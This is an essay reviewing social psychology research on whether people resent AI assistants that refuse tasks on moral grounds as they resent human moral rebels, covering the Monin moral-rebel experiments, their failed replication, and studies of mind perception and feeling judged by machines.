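# Do people resent machines that refuse on moral grounds as they resent people who do?

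## What would it mean to resent a machine for refusing?

In social psychology, a moral rebel is someone who refuses on principle to take part in something that others go along with. People who went along often dislike the rebel for refusing. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, found this dislike among participants who had done a questionable task themselves, but not among people who only watched. They traced it to the refusal's implied criticism of those who had taken part. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now also refuse things on moral grounds. Chatbots decline to write some texts, and engineers are working out when a robot should disobey an order. Psychologists know much less about whether people resent these refusals or merely find them annoying, and most of the evidence is indirect.

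Suppose a manager asks an employee to write an advertisement for an air purifier that hints at health benefits nobody has tested. The employee has doubts but writes it anyway. A day later, the manager asks a colleague to write a second version from the same brief, and the colleague declines because the advertisement would deceive buyers. The colleague says nothing about the first version and may not know who wrote it.

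In a second version of the case, the manager gives the brief to the company's AI writing assistant, which declines for the same reason. Everything else stays the same. The colleague's refusal might well sting the employee. Could the assistant's refusal sting in the same way, or would the employee just think the software was useless?

### Resentment and frustration

Frustration is the feeling of not getting what one wanted, and a jammed printer can cause it. Resentment is hostility toward an agent for the attitude that its act seems to express. Much of the philosophical writing on resentment goes back to Strawson's (1962) lecture on determinism and responsibility, *Freedom and Resentment*, which describes it as a reaction to the ill will or indifference that people perceive in someone's conduct toward them. If somebody treads on your hand, the pain may be the same whether they did it by accident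 while trying to help you or out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you will not resent the accident.

Strawson added that the attitude is sometimes more or less the whole injury, as with an insult. The colleague's refusal is close to that, because it takes nothing away from the employee, whose own advertisement is already on the manager's desk. If the refusal hurts, it is because of what the employee supposes the colleague thinks. The colleague need not wish the employee any harm, since Strawson counted contempt among the attitudes that people mind.

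Strawson also described two kinds of plea that make resentment give way. Some ("he didn't know", "he was pushed") excuse the act but leave the agent an ordinary responsible person. Others ("he's only a child") change how people see the agent and move them toward what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which the agent becomes something to manage, train, treat or avoid. People who take that attitude can fear or pity the agent but not resent it. A writing assistant seems an obvious thing to view this way. An employee who kept to the objective attitude would treat the assistant's refusal as a fault to report or a setting to change, and would not resent the assistant for it.

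People are not always so consistent. *Rage Against the Machine* (Williams, 2023), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes a supermarket self-checkout that fails to register an item's weight, locks, and waits for an attendant to confirm that everything in the cart is paid for. The locked screen makes Williams angry both because it wastes their time and because it casts a slur on their moral character. Anger at the wasted time is frustration, but anger at the slur is much closer to what Strawson meant by resentment.

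This is one philosopher's report of their own feelings, and Williams is not sure that the checkout is the real target, since it so directly reflects the shop's interest in preventing losses. Anger at ChatGPT seems to Williams more likely to be aimed at the machine itself, because its makers do not directly determine its output. Williams proposes a stance between Strawson's two, in which people react somewhat personally to the values a machine seems to express, without holding it fully responsible. The employee could likewise resent the assistant, the company that trained it, or both. Whether that resentment would be reasonable is a separate question, since a person can be certain that software has no opinion of them and still resent it.

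Resentment and frustration are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated from chat logs how a refusal affects a conversation, using the fact that the same language model will sometimes refuse and sometimes answer nearly identical prompts. For about half of the models with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal cut the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In one set of logs, a refusal appeared to raise that chance, which Kireyev attributed to persistent users retrying the same request. Some of the users who left may have taken offence, while others may simply have gone to look for a tool that would do the job, and the logs can't distinguish between them.

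### Five sources of annoyance

Annoyance at a machine's refusal could come from at least five places.

- The refusal blocks a goal. This needs no moral content at all: in an experiment with 599 people, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that participants were less satisfied with a plain statement of inability than with a false answer, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones.
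- The refusal takes away a freedom. Psychologists call the response reactance, which *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* describes as a motivational state that arises when something threatens or removes people's freedom of behavior and that drives them to restore it.
- A tool or servant has disobeyed. Machines "exist to ultimately do our bidding", as Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, put it, and they retell an old story about a household robot that decides not to fetch a beer and promptly goes back to the manufacturer.
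- A machine has made a moral decision. The employee may think that only people should judge what deceives a buyer, and may object to the assistant's doing so even while agreeing with its verdict.
- The refusal carries a reproach. Anticipated reproach is the expectation that a refuser thinks badly of those who complied, whether or not the refuser says so. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, explain why the refuser can stay silent: moral rules apply to everybody, so anyone who cites one for their own conduct implicitly indicts those who act otherwise.

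People would resent a machine as they resent a moral rebel only if they expected it to reproach them. An owner who sees a machine's disobedience as insolence may resent it too, but that grievance is about rank, not about whether the owner behaved decently.

Two distinctions help separate these sources. The first is between an ethical refusal ("I won't, because it is wrong") and a technical refusal ("I can't, because I lack the ability or the information"). Slavkovik and colleagues give an example of each. A robot cannot make a sandwich because there is no food in the house, and an assistant will not write and send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords, because doing so would be immoral. Both refusals leave users without what they asked for. If the blocked goal were the only source of annoyance, the two refusals should be about equally annoying.

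Reproach could explain any extra annoyance at the ethical refusal, but so could the fact that "I won't" sounds more like disobedience than "I can't" and presents the user with a machine's moral opinion. Slavkovik and colleagues would let users override an ethical refusal, provided the users understand which norm they are breaking and accept liability for it. Few people would propose an override for a colleague's conscience, which suggests that people may hear the same words differently from a machine than from a colleague.

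The other distinction is between an involved participant, who has done the questionable task, and an observer, who only watches or reads about it. The employee is an involved participant, and a friend who hears the story is an observer. Anticipated reproach should trouble the employee but leave the friend free to admire the refuser, because the friend wrote no advertisement. General distrust of machines with moral opinions should show up in both. The comparison works here because neither of them wanted anything from the refuser, whereas in most encounters with chatbots the user does want something.

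### Watching a refusal and being refused

In the experiments on moral rebels, the refuser is a peer who turns down a task set by the experimenter. The participant has already done that task and asks nothing of the peer. But a chatbot usually refuses a request from its user. In the everyday version of the advertisement case, the employee would ask the assistant to write the copy, before any copy exists, and the assistant would refuse.

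The employee who asks the assistant for copy and gets none has lost something, and may have lost some freedom of action as well. These losses could explain much of the employee's anger even if the employee doesn't feel judged. So although both situations involve a refusal on moral grounds and an unhappy person, a finding that users dislike a chatbot's refusals is weak evidence that the moral-rebel effect extends to machines.

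When a chatbot refuses, it also comments on the request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 language models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited the model's rules or guidelines, and 1% said the model was unable to comply. Drawing on research into how people account for their behavior, Li and colleagues conclude that claiming inability puts the blame on the speaker, citing a rule puts it on an outside authority, and giving an ethical reason puts it on the person who asked. Politeness does not necessarily help. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, found that chatbot refusals tend to raise the stakes between chatbot and user, although they open apologetically.

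The 70% is a share of refusals of harmful prompts, not of everything chatbots decline. Li and colleagues also analyzed only the wording and did not test how readers took it. Still, a chatbot that calls a request deceptive states its criticism openly, whereas the colleague never mentioned the employee, who had to imagine the reproach. People might well take offence at a chatbot's stated criticism, yet never imagine that a machine looks down on them when it declines someone else's request without comment.

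The mismatch can also hide an effect. When the assistant refuses to write misleading copy, the employee who asked for it has not yet misled anybody. They can drop the idea, or tell themselves they were only trying it out. Neither is possible once they have handed in the advertisement, and the dislike of moral rebels appeared in people who had already complied. So a user who takes a chatbot's refusal calmly might not stay calm on learning that the assistant had turned down a job they had agreed to do themselves.

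Keeping the situation fixed while changing the refuser gives four cases.

| Who asked for the advertisement | A colleague refuses | An AI system refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The manager, after the employee had written one | The setting of the moral-rebel experiments | Apparently untested |
| The employee | An awkward moment between coworkers | The usual chatbot refusal |

The match is imperfect even within the top row. The colleague had the same manager as the employee and something to lose by saying no, so the colleague's refusal shows the employee that a person in the same position could have refused. The assistant has no job to lose, so the employee may find its example easier to dismiss, however sharply it words the refusal. But a comparison along the top row keeps the employee's own conduct and interests the same. Comparing the moral-rebel experiments (top left) with ordinary chatbot use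 (bottom right) changes the refuser and also what the employee has done and stands to lose.

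## Why do people resent humans who refuse on principle?

Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), who study moral objectors in organizations, contrast them with whistleblowers. A whistleblower reports something clearly unethical to people who don't know about it, whereas an objector complains about something more debatable to people who are often complicit in it. Those people have their own conduct to defend, as does the employee who wrote the air purifier advertisement. Monin and colleagues ran four experiments to find out how having conduct to defend affects people's opinion of someone who refuses.

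### The four experiments

In the first experiment, the questionable task was to make a speech against one's own opinion. Participants agreed to do it, then rated another person who had either also agreed or refused on principle. Observers rated the same person without having made a speech.

The other three experiments used a detective exercise, described in *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017), in which participants read about a burglary and picked the most likely culprit from three suspects. Two suspects were white men, and the third was a Black man with a criminal record and no alibi. Nearly everyone accused the Black man. Participants then saw a form supposedly filled in by another participant. This person was either an obedient peer, who had also accused the Black suspect, or a rebel, who had refused to choose on the grounds that it was offensive to make a Black man the obvious suspect.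 Participants said how much they would like to work with this person, how much they would like them as a friend and how much they respected them, and the researchers averaged the three answers.

The figures below come from *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a Replication Index blog post that re-examines the statistics. The effect size *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

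| Task | People analyzed | Liking among people who had done the task (obedient peer / rebel) | Liking among observers (obedient peer / rebel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 60 | 0.59 / −0.50 (*d* = 1.19) | 0.07 / 0.90 (*d* = 0.72) |
| Line-up | 49 | 0.50 / −0.67 (*d* = 0.71) | 0.12 / 0.98 (*d* = 0.53) |
| Line-up, men only | 117 | 1.63 / 0.53 (*d* = 0.61) | No clear difference (*d* = 0.27) |
| Line-up with self-affirmation | 67 | Lower for the rebel (*d* = 0.96) | No observers |

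(The blog post prints the speakers' rating of the rebel as 0.50, but the effect size makes sense only if the figure is negative.)

In all four experiments, people who had done the task liked the rebel less than the obedient peer. The evidence that observers preferred the rebel is weaker than later summaries suggest. Their preference was statistically significant (a gap that large would rarely arise by chance alone) only in the speech experiment. In the first line-up experiment, neither group's preference was significant on its own. But the difference between the groups was significant in each of the first three experiments, with refusal hurting the rebel's standing more among people who had done the task than among those who had not.

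To look for the reason, the third experiment asked participants extra questions after they had rated the other person, including how they thought that person would feel about them. Those who had accused the Black suspect expected the rebel to dislike them, and this expectation statistically accounted for their lower liking of the rebel. This suggests that they disliked the rebel because they expected to be disliked, but the order of the questions weakens the evidence. People who have just reported disliking somebody may assume that the feeling is mutual.

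In the fourth experiment, everyone did the line-up first. Before seeing the other person's form, some participants spent eight minutes writing about a recent occasion when they had shown a quality they valued in themselves. Psychologists use this exercise, called self-affirmation, to make people feel less threatened. The other participants listed what they had eaten. Those who wrote about themselves liked the rebel much more than those who listed food (*d* = 1.30), and the rejection disappeared. The essays had nothing to do with the burglary or the rebel, so the most likely explanation is that the refusal had threatened people's view of themselves as decent and the essay had offset that threat. An essay that merely cheered people up might have had some of the same effect.

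### Being worse, being wrong and being judged

In *Holier than me?*, Monin (2007) distinguishes three ways a refusal can threaten people. The employee may feel less honest than the colleague who declined (moral inferiority). The employee may also start to wonder whether the advertisement was wrong, having never considered that they could say no to it (moral confusion). And the employee may suspect that the colleague thinks badly of them (anticipated reproach).

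Unlike inferiority and confusion, which are about oneself, reproach is about somebody else's opinion, and people can feel it without agreeing with that opinion. Monin gives the example of a driver who doesn't see the choice of a car as a moral matter but still resents the sanctimony of people with hybrids.

An employee could read the AI assistant's refusal, realize that the advertisement was misleading and feel ashamed, while believing that the assistant has no opinion of anyone. That shame would not be evidence that people resent machines as they resent moral rebels.

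Monin also points out that dislike is only one way people deal with the threat. They can question the refuser's motives (the colleague is showing off for the boss), or they can grant the good intentions and call the refuser naive or weak. He suggests that people are left with outright dislike when the act is plainly moral and took some courage. A researcher who measured only liking could therefore miss people who defended themselves by calling the refuser naive.

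The rebel experiments can't cleanly separate reproach from the other two threats. Minson and Monin note that making the speech or accusing the Black suspect may already have made participants uncomfortable, and the rebel may only have revived the discomfort. The mediation result doesn't separate the threats either, because participants said whether the rebel would dislike them, not whether the rebel would think them immoral. Minson and Monin therefore asked meat-eaters about vegetarians, since most meat-eaters have eaten meat since childhood without much guilt.

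Their first study asked 47 meat-eating students to rate morality on a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to +3 (extremely moral). The students gave themselves an average of 1.60 and guessed that most vegetarians, on seeing what they ate, would give them −0.47. They rated vegetarians about a third of a point more moral than other people, but expected vegetarians to see a gap of nearly three points. When asked for three words that came to mind about vegetarians, 47% of the students gave at least one negative word. Most of the negative words were about character, such as "preachy", "self-righteous" and "judgmental". The more superior a student expected vegetarians to feel toward meat-eaters, the more negative that student's words were (a correlation of −0.52).

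A correlation can't show whether expecting judgment leads people to dislike vegetarians, since people who already find vegetarians annoying may imagine them as smug. So Minson and Monin had half of another 255 students answer questions about their own morality and how vegetarians would judge it before rating vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence. The other half did the ratings first. Students who imagined the judgment before rating vegetarians rated them about a third of a standard deviation less favorably.

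The effect is modest, but the researchers changed only the order of the questions. They told the students nothing new about vegetarians, so any reproach the students felt came from the students themselves. The students also seem to have exaggerated it. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, including 24 vegetarians, meat-eaters expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14, while the vegetarians' actual average was −0.33. If people can resent contempt that is mostly imaginary, a machine's lack of contempt would not be enough to prevent people from resenting it.

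Oddly, the students who had first imagined being judged, and who then disparaged vegetarians, were slightly less keen on eating meat than the others. Minson and Monin speculate that these students had less need to attack the argument after attacking the vegetarians. The raw difference was not statistically significant. Still, disliking the person who refuses and rejecting their reasons may be separate reactions, so it would be useful for a study of machines to measure both.

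Minson and Monin describe the general attitude toward vegetarians as ambivalence, which falls short of hatred. Just over half of the students in the first study wrote only neutral or positive words. Minson and Monin never asked for comparable ratings of meat-eaters, so their evidence concerns what makes opinions of vegetarians worse, not whether people rate vegetarians worse than anybody else.

### Two simpler explanations

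People who had accused the Black suspect might have disliked the rebel without feeling threatened. Perhaps they feared that praising someone who called the exercise racist would make them look bad to the experimenter, since they had just accused a man in it. Or perhaps they had worked through the line-up as an ordinary puzzle and already decided it was harmless, so the rebel seemed to be overreacting. Observers encountered the task and the complaint together, so they had no earlier impression to defend.

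O'Connor and Monin (2016, *When principled deviance becomes moral threat*) tested both explanations in one study and ruled them out. In a second study, they separated the two things a moral rebel does, taking a principled stance and rebelling, and concluded that both seem to contribute to the dislike. They too trace the dislike to people imagining that the moral person would reject them.

The second study complicates any comparison with machines. In the office, a colleague who voices the objection but writes the copy anyway would show principle without rebellion, while one who declines because they can't be bothered would show rebellion without principle. If people like someone less for breaking ranks even without a moral reason, then part of the original effect isn't specifically moral. An AI assistant that refused a task could provoke only that part. Its users would then look resentful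 on a liking scale even if none of them felt judged.

### The failed replication

In the 2010s, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, tried to repeat 100 studies published in 2008. Of the 97 that had reported a significant result, 36% found one again, but the rebel study did not. Taylor Holubar repeated its fourth experiment online with people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. After exclusions, 20 people rated an obedient peer, 28 rated a rebel after listing food, and 27 rated a rebel after the self-affirmation exercise. The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly (*p* = .147, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time).

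The failure is less clear-cut for dislike alone. Participants who had listed food gave the obedient peer an average of 0.98 and the rebel 0.27. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts and is about half a standard deviation, roughly half the effect in the original fourth experiment. Its *p* value was .097, above the usual limit of .05. As Replication Index points out, Holubar chose the sample size by assuming an effect as large as the fourth experiment's, although the earlier line-up experiments had found smaller ones. With groups of 20 and 28 people, a real effect of half a standard deviation would miss significance more often than not.

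The replication also changed the self-affirmation exercise, and Monin objected to this in his reply. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* (Bressan, 2019) reports that participants wrote a median of 112 words about themselves in the laboratory, but only 29 online, where they had no set time. The rebel was also meant to be a peer. In the original study he was a fellow student of about the same age, but in the replication the median age gap was 15 years, and people may find it easier to dismiss a rebel from another generation. Bressan had a stake in the matter, because the same project had failed to replicate one of her own findings, and she concedes that nobody has shown that these differences caused the null result. Still, an exercise that most people rushed through is a poor test of whether self-affirmation works.

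The original experiments also have problems. Replication Index argues that their *p* values are suspiciously close together, several of them just under the significance threshold, and concludes that the researchers probably used questionable practices, such as selective reporting, to get significant results. But the statistical test behind this accusation gives only borderline results (*p* = .049 across the first three experiments) and uses six comparisons, so it is weak evidence. A more ordinary worry is that the first two experiments had about 12 to 15 people in each group, and significant effects from groups that small tend to be overestimates.

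A replication atlas run by FORRT, a project that promotes open research, lists two attempts to repeat the study by Monin and colleagues, both marked as failed. One is Holubar's, and the other comes from a collection of student replication projects that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023. The two may overlap, so counting them as separate failures would be unwise.

Of the original findings, the self-affirmation result has lost the most support, because it depended on one small experiment and did not replicate. The dislike itself is probably real but smaller than first reported. The replication did not test the reversal between participants and observers, because it had no observers.

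### People who admire the refuser

Plenty of people like moral rebels. When researchers asked adolescents and young adults about a morally rebellious peer, both groups reported relatively favorable attitudes, and the favor was strongest among those who were rebellious in this way themselves. This fits the theory well enough. The respondents had not just given in to something that the peer refused, so they were in the observers' position, and those with a habit of refusing had the least to be reproached for. (They may also have liked the peer for being similar to them.)

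The theory has more difficulty explaining results from people who had complied. In *Evaluating others if they stand up for their moral convictions*, Cramwinckel, Van den Bos and Dijk (2021) asked 207 students at Utrecht University, most of whom supported gay rights, to write an essay for or against gay rights. Each student then read about someone who had refused on moral grounds to write one of these essays. Students thought better of the person who refused if the essay was anti-gay, whether or not they had just written such an essay themselves. In a second experiment, all the students wrote the anti-gay essay, and they again viewed someone who had refused on principle to write it favorably.

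These experiments were larger than most of the originals, and the first had about 50 people in each group. The outcome may have differed because the Utrecht students knew from the start that they were writing against their convictions, whereas people doing the line-up may have noticed nothing wrong until the rebel pointed it out. That would explain the line-up result but not the 2008 speech experiment, in which participants also knowingly argued against their own opinion and still strongly disliked the rebel.

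The comparisons also differ, because the Utrecht students never rated an obedient peer. In the first experiment, the alternative to the principled refuser was a person who thought homosexuality immoral, which most of the students would have found off-putting. They could have admired the refuser and still preferred the company of someone who had given in as they had. Even so, the experiments make it hard to argue that giving in reliably turns people against those who refuse.

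In the second experiment, the students thought less of themselves after reading about the principled refuser, but only if they expected the experimenter to read their essays. So a refusal can make people feel worse about themselves without making them dislike the refuser.

### Four signs of anticipated reproach

If people resent a refuser because they expect the refuser to reproach them, four things should follow, and researchers can look for each of them when the refuser is a machine.

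The dislike should appear in involved people and not in observers, and the evidence for this is fair. The difference between the two groups was significant in all three original experiments that tested it, and O'Connor and Monin addressed the most obvious innocent explanations. Monin adds that the difference was greatest among people for whom being moral is central to their self-image, as expected if the threat is a moral one. But the samples were small, and the Utrecht students' opinion of the refuser did not depend on what they had written.

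A principled refusal should also provoke more dislike than a non-moral one, but the evidence conflicts. Cramwinckel, van Dijk and colleagues (2013), in *The threat of moral refusers for one's self-concept and the protective function*, had participants taste a sausage and then introduced them to someone who had declined it, for moral reasons or for others. Participants disliked the moral refuser more. They also rated themselves lower and showed a cardiovascular pattern associated with threat, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer. But in a virtual version of the taste test with 245 participants, people liked a refuser who cited animal welfare *more* than refusers who cited the environment, their health or no moral reason. The second Utrecht experiment also included a non-moral refuser, who could not type because of an injury. This is the human equivalent of a technical refusal.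 Even with this comparison, the students showed no hostility toward the moral refuser, who was able to type the essay.

The third sign is that people dislike refusers because they believe the refusers think badly of them. It has the best support of the four, because Minson and Monin both measured this belief and brought it to mind in some people but not others. Those reminded of it had lower opinions of vegetarians. The effect was small, and it concerned a familiar group that is already the subject of jokes and stereotypes. For an individual rebel, the only evidence is the mediation result from the third line-up experiment, which is limited by the awkward order of the questions and the measure of expected dislike.

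Finally, self-affirmation should reduce the dislike. The only strong evidence for this is the original fourth experiment. The only direct replication failed, but it used a much weaker exercise, so the question is open. A related experiment offers some indirect support. People who had completed a task and then saw someone else refuse it became more moralistic, unless they had first thought about a personal quality they valued. Attempts to protect people's moral self-image by other means have had mixed results. In the sausage study by Cramwinckel and colleagues, participants who cleaned their hands before meeting the moral refuser did not show the usual dislike. But in *The underlying effect of physical cleansing in a moral threat situation*, a student thesis that used the same task, participants who cleaned their hands disliked the refuser more.

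## Can people feel judged by a machine?

The meat-eaters who imagined vegetarians' contempt had no reason to doubt that vegetarians have opinions about other people, but an employee whose AI assistant has just declined to write the air purifier advertisement may well doubt that the assistant has any. To expect reproach from it, the employee would have to treat it, at some level, as capable of thinking badly of them, and care what it thought.

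### How much mind people see in machines

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for the extent to which people see something as having a mind, whether or not it has one. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) studied this using 2,399 surveys completed by visitors to a website. The surveys used photographs and short descriptions to introduce 13 characters, including a fetus, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked a single question about all 78 possible pairs of characters, such as which of the two was better able to feel pain.

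Eighteen of the questions concerned mental capacities, and the answers fell into two clusters. One, which Gray and colleagues called experience, covers eleven capacities mostly related to feeling, such as hunger, fear, pain, rage and pride. The other, agency, covers self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents also judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and their answers correlated much more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22).

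*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that people placed Kismet's agency between a chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, but its experience close to a dead person's. It isn't obvious whether a judge needs agency or experience. Contempt is a feeling, as are the rage and pride that might go with it, which suggests that a judge needs experience. But the respondents also credited God with much agency and little experience, and few believers would find God's disapproval easier to bear for that reason. Perhaps a judge only needs to know right from wrong and what the person did.

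Ladak and colleagues also collected newer ratings from 975 people in the United States. Each person saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 entities, drawn from a set of 26 that included 14 AI systems. They rated each entity from 0 to 100 on agency, experience and moral agency (the capacity to do right or wrong).

| | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human | Where ChatGPT came |
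|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 94 | Above a hard drive, below an ant |
| Experience | 5 (Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 | Similar to a rock |
| Moral agency | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (Tesla's self-driving car) | 94 | Similar to a cat |

The moral agency score was based on two questions, how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to bear responsibility for a bad outcome, which may be why a car scored highest. Neither question was about whether ChatGPT could disapprove of anybody. People might think it silly to blame a chatbot and still think it can tell a misleading advertisement from an honest one.

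Someone who works with an assistant every day may also see more in it than a survey respondent with two sentences to go on. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. They also cite a national survey in which only 10% of Americans called ChatGPT sentient. Yet in the survey behind the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, most people attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT, and heavier users attributed more. The two survey results can be reconciled, because people who would not call a chatbot sentient may still think it has a little consciousness.

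An assistant that refuses an order gives its user evidence that it is independent but hardly any that it has feelings. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) compared describing an AI as autonomous with describing it as sentient. People saw more of a mind in the AI when it was described as sentient, but found it more threatening when it was described as autonomous. So a refusal might make users worry about what the assistant will do next without making them feel any less decent.

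### Could the assistant have said yes?

A human rebel is a possible judge and also someone in the same position who said no. This suggests a second condition, comparability, which is that a refuser makes people look bad by comparison only if it could have complied and if it gave something up by refusing.

If engineers trained the assistant to turn down deceptive advertising, its refusal seems to take no honesty or courage, just as a car shows no prudence when it won't start until the driver fastens the seat belt. The assistant also had no job to lose by refusing.

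But training alone can't settle the matter. The colleague who refused didn't choose their upbringing either, and people don't usually think less of someone's honesty because their parents taught it to them. It also isn't quite true that the assistant had to refuse. In Kireyev's chat logs, the same model sometimes answered a prompt very like one it had refused, although that looks more like chance than choice. The employee's objection is harder to answer if it is that principles come easily to an assistant that doesn't have to earn a living.

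How much this comforts the employee depends on what they feel. It is a good answer to moral inferiority, the sense of being less honest than the refuser, because the assistant's refusal took no honesty. But it doesn't address moral confusion, since the advertisement misleads buyers no matter who points that out. The employee might even reason that a brief must be pretty bad if software built to follow instructions refuses it. And a refuser who gives up nothing can still reproach others. Someone who has never liked the taste of meat sacrifices nothing by being vegetarian, but may still disapprove of meat-eaters.

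People may also feel shown up by a machine even if they believe they have no reason to. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* describes people who automatically respond to a computer as if it had a humanlike mind, even though they acknowledge it has none. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a participant who had talked with a chatbot for a month said, "It has a mind of its own." *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* measured a chatbot's perceived agency partly by how far people agreed that "The AI could have chosen not to respond in this way." Asking users to rate the same statement after a refusal would help show whether they saw the refusal as a decision.

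The limited evidence on machines as moral examples favors the comparability argument. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that people have weaker moral emotions when an AI system does a good deed than when a person does, and that this makes them less inclined to do good themselves. An earlier review, *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), concludes that adults on balance do not conform to machines as they do to people, although all the experiments on conformity concerned non-moral behavior. If a machine's good example does not inspire people much, it probably does not shame them much either.

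### Machines as witnesses

The most direct evidence on feeling judged comes from shops and pharmacies. In *Robots do not judge*, Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022) sent 98 students to collect a free product and let them choose whether to name it aloud to a robot or to a student assistant who spoke in a monotone and kept a straight face. Of the students collecting the product they found most embarrassing (hemorrhoid cream, a sex toy or a chlamydia test), 75% chose the robot, compared with 32% of those collecting something innocuous, such as hand cream.

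Another of their experiments directly measured how judged people felt. The 407 participants imagined picking up antibiotics from a robot or a human, then rated on a seven-point scale how much they worried that others were evaluating them badly.

| Reason for the antibiotics | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually transmitted disease | 2.77 | 4.10 |
| Ear infection | 2.21 | 2.10 |

The embarrassing prescription increased people's worry about being judged. The increase was two points with a human behind the counter and about half a point with a robot. Even that half point may have little to do with the robot, because the question was about "others" and people could have been thinking of the rest of the queue.

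Researchers disagree about why people feel less judged by a machine. Interviewees in *Service robots agency and embarrassing service encounters* pointed to the robot's reduced agency. In six studies of 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative evaluation less after getting support from an AI system than from a human, and traced this to low expectations of the system's capacity for experience. An assistant that refuses to help with a misleading advertisement shows some agency but no obvious feeling. People should therefore feel somewhat more judged by it if the agency explanation is right, but not if the experience explanation is.

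Feeling unjudged does not always make people more open. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that participants shared more personal information with a chatbot when they believed it was a person, and found the conversation more supportive. People want understanding as well as privacy, and someone who can understand them can also disapprove of them.

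Among the studies that Guo and colleagues cite, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) concluded that people do not feel guilty about exploiting machines, and Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) concluded that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI. These findings don't show that people are indifferent to what machines think, because guilt toward a victim depends on believing that the victim can suffer. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, people's reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with the experience they attributed to it (0.85) and only weakly with the agency (0.26). People could therefore feel no guilt about cheating a machine that cannot be hurt, and still feel uncomfortable when it catches them cheating someone else.

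Delegation comes closer to that situation because the person who loses out is human. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026), 600 people told an agent how strongly to favor profit over accuracy when reporting die rolls. Inaccurate reports could cost a charity money. People made more unethical requests when the agent was a large language model than when it was another person.

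One explanation for the rise in unethical requests to models is that asking someone to cheat reveals what you are like, and people mind revealing this less to a model than to a person. Another is that people expect a model to do as it's told, whereas a human agent might refuse, so there is less point in asking one. Purcell and colleagues let 300 observers pay to cancel an instruction-giver's gain and pass it to the charity. The observers did this more often when the request was more unethical, but whether a person or a model had received the request made no difference. They did not regard cheating through a model as more acceptable, so it's unlikely that the requests rose simply because everybody thinks it is.

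People may care less about their social image around machines. Guo and colleagues conclude from their review that people who interact with AI become less sensitive to social evaluation and stick less closely to moral principles. People may still worry that a machine will tell somebody what they did, though Köbis and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody yet knew how much people would fear a machine partner reporting them. An employee might not mind being judged by an assistant but worry that a manager will read its logs, in which case they fear the manager's judgment.

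Most of these machines did not comment on what people were doing. The pharmacy robot just handed over antibiotics, and someone who is ill has done nothing wrong in any case. An assistant that calls an advertisement deceptive, however, is commenting on what the person is doing.

In Holthöwer and van Doorn's restaurant experiment, a machine does confront people with a mistake. The 380 participants imagined a robot or human host turning them away, either because they had forgotten to book or because the restaurant was full. The host then suggested another restaurant with the same owners. Those who had forgotten to book were slightly more willing to accept the suggestion from a robot (3.77 on a seven-point scale) than from a human (3.50). When the restaurant was full, the type of host made no clear difference. So a robot can refuse people and remind them of their own mistake with less damage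 than a person would do. The gap is small, though, and forgetting to book a table is hardly a moral failing.

### Machines that give a verdict

Nash, Lea and colleagues (2018), in another study covered by Guo and colleagues' review, found that rejection by a robot lowers people's self-esteem. So a machine's treatment of people can change how they see themselves, as a moral rebel's refusal is supposed to do. But feeling unwanted is different from feeling immoral, and people may take rejection personally without thinking the robot has found fault with their conduct.

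Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, tested how people respond to personal evaluations. Each of 40 participants saw a series of adjectives, each followed by a verdict. The verdicts supposedly came from another participant they had met, from ChatGPT or from AICA-2, an invented AI that the researchers described as conscious, but were actually random. Participants rated negative feedback as more unpleasant than neutral or positive feedback, and their ratings did not differ detectably between the supposed senders.

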